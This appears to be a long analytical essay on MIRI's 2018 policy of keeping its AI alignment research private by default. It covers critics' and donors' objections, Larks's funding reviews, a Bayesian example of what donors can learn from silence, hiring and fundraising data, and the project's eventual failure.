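
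About a year later, a LessWrong user who had spent a lot of their career around people trying to keep secrets criticised the policy much more harshly, calling it "probably very counterproductive". Another user had guessed that the critic wouldn't object, since the policy didn't seem to be an attempt to hide things from the US government. The critic argued that among more than two or three people, secrecy can only control how fast information spreads. An interesting idea eventually leaks, and once it reaches a large institution it may spread to the entire staff, perhaps through the internal newsletter. Meanwhile, MIRI's own allies would get its ideas late, through rumour and negotiation. The critic thought these allies were good at absorbing new ideas and changing course quickly, so slowing their communication would hurt them more than it would hurt anyone building dangerous systems.

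Soares could accept some of this, because he wanted long delays, and an idea that leaks after ten years has still been delayed. The critic's point about allies is harder to answer, because MIRI can't tell only the people who need to know if it doesn't know who they are. The critic argued from experience in computer security and had no example of MIRI's secrecy failing in this way, but the history of Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell illustrates the same difficulty.

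### The donor's problem

Soares had listed the difficulty for donors among the policy's drawbacks. Larks examined this difficulty in December 2018, in an annual review of AI safety organizations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The review compares each group's output with its budget, roughly as a securities analyst would. Larks was sympathetic to MIRI, having donated to it for many years and once been a summer fellow there, and had friends on the staff.

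Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*, and blamed the nondisclosure policy. Although MIRI had announced the policy only a month earlier, it had kept its exploratory work private since 2017. Larks had understood that the secret research would mostly add to the existing programmes, and was surprised that the new default covered those programmes too.

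Larks took seriously the arguments both for and against funding secret research. Donors who give to anybody claiming that their work is important and has to be secret will eventually fund a charlatan, but donors who refuse are rewarding researchers for revealing ideas that may be dangerous. MIRI was the sort of place where one would expect extreme secrecy to be necessary, but there were less flattering explanations for its silence. It might have failed to produce anything publishable, its researchers might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or it might even be doing something bad and not want to be caught.

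A made-up example shows what a donor loses even if MIRI is completely honest. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that a research group is doing good work. Suppose also that an open group goes a whole year without publishing 10% of the time if its work is good, and 90% of the time if it isn't. After a silent year, the donor should think

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{0.7\times 0.1}{0.7\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.9}\approx 0.21.$$

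If the group has announced that it will rarely publish, silence is about equally likely whether its work is good or bad, so a donor who was 70% confident in the work stays at 70%. This protects a group from losing the donor's confidence when its work is bad, but also takes away its best way to raise that confidence when its work is good. The donor has to rely on an earlier opinion, based on a record that gets older every year.

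One option Larks considered was for donors to fund secret research by "impeccably deontologically moral people", meaning people who strictly follow moral rules that the donor understands and trusts. Larks didn't think this described MIRI, or many other organizations. Donors could also hope that employees would leak news of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret, but this wouldn't expose a team sincerely working on a dead end, because there would be no wrongdoing to leak.

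A more practical remedy was for large donors to become insiders, read the secret work, and publicly approve it for the benefit of smaller donors. Larks noted that if MIRI was doing this, it had not said so publicly. Such an insider would need enough expertise to judge the research and enough independence to say if it was bad, and small donors would have to trust the insider instead of MIRI. Larks also suggested that MIRI might then decide it no longer needed small donors. Doing without them could be difficult because, by Larks's account, Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its funding to half of what a charity needed.

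MIRI could also report on its projects without revealing the ideas behind them. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of its projects with their costs and, for any that were too dangerous to describe, at least the hours worked and the general type of project. Such a list would show donors how their money was spent, but not whether the research was good. Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, replied that secrecy was not the reason it didn't publish complete lists of outputs and spending.

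Larks wrote the final decision in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could first reach their own conclusions. Larks could not "in good faith" give to MIRI that year because of its lack of disclosure. But Larks also noted that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organization in the review, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The reserves would last about a year and a half, and Larks generally thought a year was enough. Larks might therefore not have given to MIRI even if it had published everything. Larks gave instead to groups including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, whose published work was plentiful and impressive.

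### The argument a year later

In December 2019 Larks again declined to donate to MIRI, for nearly the same reasons, despite calling the paper on learned optimization excellent. Larks also worried about MIRI's isolation. Two academic philosophers had criticized functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought their objections to the theory mostly missed the mark, but was convinced by their argument that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. Larks suspected that secrecy had made this isolation worse. MIRI pointed out that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of its papers on decision theory. The misunderstandings were in work that predated the 2018 policy, so the policy can't have caused them, but the philosophers were able to find them because MIRI had published that work.

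In a long reply on LessWrong, Pace doubted that outsiders had checked MIRI's research much more when it was open. He wrote that most of academia and industry had taken no interest, and that a few independent-minded readers, such as Christiano and Wei Dai, had basically said they didn't see why it would work. Another commenter objected that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's work and then made a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, but recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought the work "pretty terrible" before that paper. Someone also pointed to an assessment by Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI research and gave MIRI's theoretical programme about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

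The Open Philanthropy case favours openness, because although MIRI had few outside readers, this major funder was one of them and changed its mind after seeing a result it could inspect. Pace himself wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the following years, such as the one on tiling agents.

He responded more convincingly to the suspicion that secrecy was a cover for failure, pointing out that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, its best result. A group looking for an excuse would probably not have hesitated to publish it. This is good evidence that MIRI was sincere, but it doesn't address Larks's other worry, that talented and reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

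Pace and Larks disagreed more basically about what a donor should rely on. Pace had never depended on outside experts, because he didn't think this field had any he could defer to. He trusted the way MIRI's leaders reasoned, which he could follow in their essays on the general problem. Larks thought that judging people by how clever they seem leads donors to overfund skilled talkers and the donors' own friends, and preferred to look at past results. MIRI's policy withheld most of the evidence a donor like Larks would use, but little of what a donor like Pace relied on.

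A researcher whose work MIRI funded, and who published most of it, proposed a compromise. The researcher wrote that it was fair to judge a group only by its public output, but that this didn't mean disqualifying every group that kept secrets. Secret work is similar to a charity's overheads, which donors would prefer not to pay for, but what matters is how much good the whole budget does. The rule is sensible but demanding for MIRI, because donors would count the cost of its secret work without giving it credit for the results. Larks put MIRI's spending for 2019 at $6 million, against $2 million for the Berkeley centre, which had published far more. A donor could therefore follow the researcher's rule and still make the same decision as Larks.

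MIRI reported that its progress in 2019 was slower than it had expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect how much an organization likes to sell itself. Pace found it mildly reassuring, since a group trying to impress its donors would have said that everything was going well. He wrote that without reports like this he would have felt unable to make plans that depended on MIRI's secret work, because he might have waited five years only to hear that its staff had "increasingly realised this research is doomed".

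## How the policy worked and what became of the research

MIRI applied its rule more loosely than Soares had suggested in 2018. Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on learned optimization, joined the staff in late 2019 on the understanding that his work would stay public by default. In *What I’ll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that MIRI had agreed his research agenda was "a reasonable exception". He would still look for possible harms first, but would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk. He also planned to keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, because he thought making AGI safe would take an entire field.

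In a comment under the post, credited to him in MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019), Soares wrote that a research programme should be public, without "a bunch of bureaucracy", if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be. He said the rule was "there to enable researchers, not to annoy them", and he expected it to greatly benefit those who felt uneasy about publishing.

This test differs from the one he gave in 2018, when MIRI would usually need a specific safety benefit before releasing anything. The new test only required all the researchers to be confident. Logical induction might still have failed it, since MIRI's long hesitation before publishing suggests that somebody had doubts. The new test also leaves the decision to the people with the most to gain from publishing. Soares saw this danger, and because machine learning rewards publication, he expected many people to conclude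 too quickly that their work was obviously safe.

According to MIRI (2019), writing the paper on learned optimization had "significantly clarified our own thinking" and improved part of *Embedded Agency*. MIRI was also "extremely happy" with the research that people elsewhere had done in response. The paper was useful to outsiders within months, although Soares had expected them to lose little if MIRI published less.

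Edward Kmett, the Haskell programmer MIRI hired in 2018, also did much of his work in the open. He explained in early 2020 that some of his projects didn't "seem to work behind closed doors", because he needed a lot more feedback from outside. He occasionally helped with private projects close to what he knew, and he was happy with the arrangement. Somebody designing a programming language naturally wants other people to try it, but much of the private research also consisted of Haskell code and new abstractions, and it is not clear why that work needed outside feedback any less.

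### Working without outside readers

Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, spent about half his time on technical work, most of it private. In November 2019 he answered questions from the public in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, speaking for himself and not for MIRI. He said the private work involved "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math".

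Shlegeris was more specific about an older project of his own, a program that searches for good ways to store data. It provides a small example of deconfusion that anyone can check. Suppose an application keeps the same records in two different structures. It can look something up in whichever structure is faster for that question, but it has to make every change in both, so the slower structure limits the speed of updates. Shlegeris said this feels obvious once it is written down, but it wasn't obvious to him until he had worked out exactly what question he was asking.

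When asked whether secrecy would hurt MIRI's research by cutting off criticism, he said he worried very little about losing critics who wouldn't have engaged deeply anyway. He was more concerned that it would be harder to get ideas from people like Paul Christiano, who had contributed significantly to MIRI's research. But he observed that conversations with such people rarely changed MIRI's strategy, though they often changed his own mind. Physicists have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, and he didn't think alignment researchers had comparable experience. So he thought it plausible that people with different intuitions should work separately for a while and hope that some of them make enough progress to persuade the others.

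Shlegeris admitted that engaging less with critics probably made MIRI more likely to be "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking. The observation that criticism seldom changed MIRI's plans doesn't reassure me, since it could equally mean that MIRI was bad at listening. His plan also depends on the separate groups eventually sharing their findings with each other.

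Secrecy at MIRI could also isolate colleagues from each other. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in 2021 that MIRI had told researchers not to discuss their research among themselves, because some had secret projects and would have to say so if a colleague asked. Taylor thought they could have said they had a secret project without saying what it was. Defenders of MIRI replied that mainstream organizations can be just as secretive, and that an observer might learn something by noticing who began to have secrets at the same time. Taylor answered that anyone looking for AI insights would do better to read more AI papers, and suspected that the practice served to isolate people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

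Taylor's alternative looks better, but the rule's clumsiness is weak evidence of a bad motive. Taylor left before Soares announced the 2018 policy, so the complaint concerns an earlier practice. If the account is right, that practice hindered the free conversation between colleagues that Soares later wanted privacy to encourage.

### Hiring people for work they couldn't see

Soares had expected the policy to make recruiting harder, but MIRI came close to its goal of ten new research staff. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to twenty. Shlegeris had guessed in November 2018 that MIRI would hire about ten engineers in the following year, but it hired about five.

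Shlegeris attributed the shortfall to higher standards and a slower hiring process, with more internships and trials before a full offer. He also said MIRI had little management, so its engineers had to decide for themselves what to build and needed a good understanding of everything the team was doing. He didn't blame secrecy, but applicants couldn't read about the work beforehand to gain that understanding or find out whether it appealed to them.

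MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to a review by Arthur Milchior, a logician, of his experience applying to work at MIRI. Milchior had two interviews, did well in a paid two-day programming test, and went to one of the workshops for computer scientists hoping to learn why MIRI wanted developers. By the end he still had "no ideas as to what I would be doing if hired". When he asked how someone could help with alignment, a staff member suggested reading the public forums and writing down any ideas he had.

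Secrecy explains only part of this. Milchior never asked directly what the job involved, had only skimmed MIRI's papers, and doubted that the risk from AI was as high as the staff thought. MIRI turned him down after the workshop. Shlegeris considered him a really smart programmer but said MIRI rejected him because he lacked a background in AI safety.

### Donations after the announcement

The results of MIRI's year-end fundraisers seem to bear out the warning about donors in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018):

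| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $1.25 million (third target) |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | $500,000, then $1.2 million |
| 2019 | $601,120 | over 259 | $1 million |

The 2017 figures come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) and the 2019 figures from *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). For 2018, MIRI's fundraiser page lists $946,981 from 345 donors, but *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives a slightly higher total.

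Cryptocurrency accounts for the entire first drop. MIRI received 66% of its 2017 total in cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum, when prices were high, and about $850,000 in ordinary money. In 2018, only about 6% came from holders of cryptocurrency, and about $895,000 came from everyone else. So MIRI raised slightly more from other donors in the weeks after it announced the policy than it had a year earlier. Some of those donors may not yet have read the announcement, which came only a few days before the fundraiser.

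The second drop came mostly from a fall in matching funds, which sponsors add to what donors give. Matching supplied about 37% of the 2018 total, including $229,000 from a drive run by professional poker players. Without it, MIRI would have raised about $600,000 that year, almost exactly its total for 2019. The 2019 total includes at least $45,915 in matching from Facebook, so donors' own gifts also fell, but by much less than the totals in the table. The number of donors is also hard to compare, because MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one and had many more of them in 2019.

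MIRI nevertheless listed the policy among eight factors that might have hurt the 2019 fundraiser. Several donors had said they disagreed with it, or couldn't evaluate MIRI without more published research, which was also why Larks had declined to give. The list also included changes in US tax law and chance, since one to four large donors usually strongly affect the result and nobody gave more than $100,000 that year. MIRI didn't know how much each factor mattered. The policy cost it some money, but these totals can't show how much.

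Large funders make the effect still harder to see. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in its third year under the policy, having received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others (MIRI, 2020). A single large funder can make up for the loss of many small donors, and Open Philanthropy, which supplied more than two-thirds of that money, had already formed a good opinion of MIRI from research it could read.

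### From "steady progress" to failure

At the end of 2019, Soares still thought the new research directions were on a productive track. In his report, which MIRI published with its fundraiser, he described "steadily feeling less confused each week than the week before". He and his colleagues would puzzle over a problem for hours and then realize they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might notice, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Separate pieces of theory would then turn out to be the same, and the whole theory would become simpler.

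But he was disappointed by how long this was taking. He had expected more exciting results by then, and had instead spent the time deconfusing himself and "shoring up my frameworks". He expected such results "reasonably soon".

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether they had carried the project out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. He still had some hope in the theory. None of the alternatives that other researchers were pursuing looked much better to MIRI's leaders. Some of the staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

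The weekly feeling of being less confused had therefore been a poor predictor of results. The feeling may still have been accurate, since people who understand a problem better can also see more easily that their approach won't solve it. But if the team had come to understand the subject much better, it would probably have some idea which of Soares's three explanations was right.

The policy did not visibly speed up the research, although Soares had predicted it would. He may still have been right, because the same work might have gone even more slowly in public. Abram Demski, who had experience of both secret and public research at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He also found it hard to see how secret work was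 supposed to do any good. There had always been an idea that "something would happen" if MIRI came up with something good enough, but he had never been clear about what.

Demski was looking for a job when he wrote this and described himself as somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He still thought some research should be secret, roughly the kind that could produce dangerous capabilities. His account is one person's impression, but he had tried secrecy and accepted part of the case for it.

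The pandemic also produced some evidence about the retreats that Soares had cited in favour of privacy. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural places, where many of the researchers lived and worked together. MIRI reported that research and coordination felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was giving up the work begun in 2017. It credited the quiet and the company of other researchers. Since the work was already private before the move, a retreat can evidently help people think without any change in secrecy.

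### What MIRI published, and what it still hasn't

Most of MIRI's other research in 2020 was private too, and it warned that its public work was "unrepresentative" of the whole. It named two public results as the most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of modelling agents in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Both address the problem facing Emmy, the agent who is part of the world she is trying to understand, and both are part of the older mathematical work that the new directions were supposed to supplement.

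By 2024 MIRI had largely stopped counting on its own research. MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications, to make an international agreement between major governments more likely. It closed the Agent Foundations team the same year, and Demski lost his job as a result. Hubinger had already left for Anthropic in January 2023. MIRI's next fundraiser, in 2025, was the most successful in its history. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that it raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors were now mostly funding efforts to persuade the public and governments, and they could see that work for themselves.

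As of December 2026, MIRI does not appear to have released the main body of its private research or announced an end to the rule. A member of its communications staff, discussing why MIRI had not explained its research well, wrote that "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose", which leaves open whether the secrecy had ended. A LessWrong commenter who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade thought the confidential period had lasted four or five years, but said they understood that period much less well than the rest.

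The same commenter argued with Taylor about whether MIRI had ever planned to build a powerful AI itself. The commenter doubted it but couldn't rule it out, and Taylor said confidentiality made it hard to know how much influence MIRI thought it had. Researchers outside MIRI who want to find an alternative to gradient descent have a more practical difficulty. They can read that MIRI tried and largely failed, but not which alternatives it tried or where they failed.
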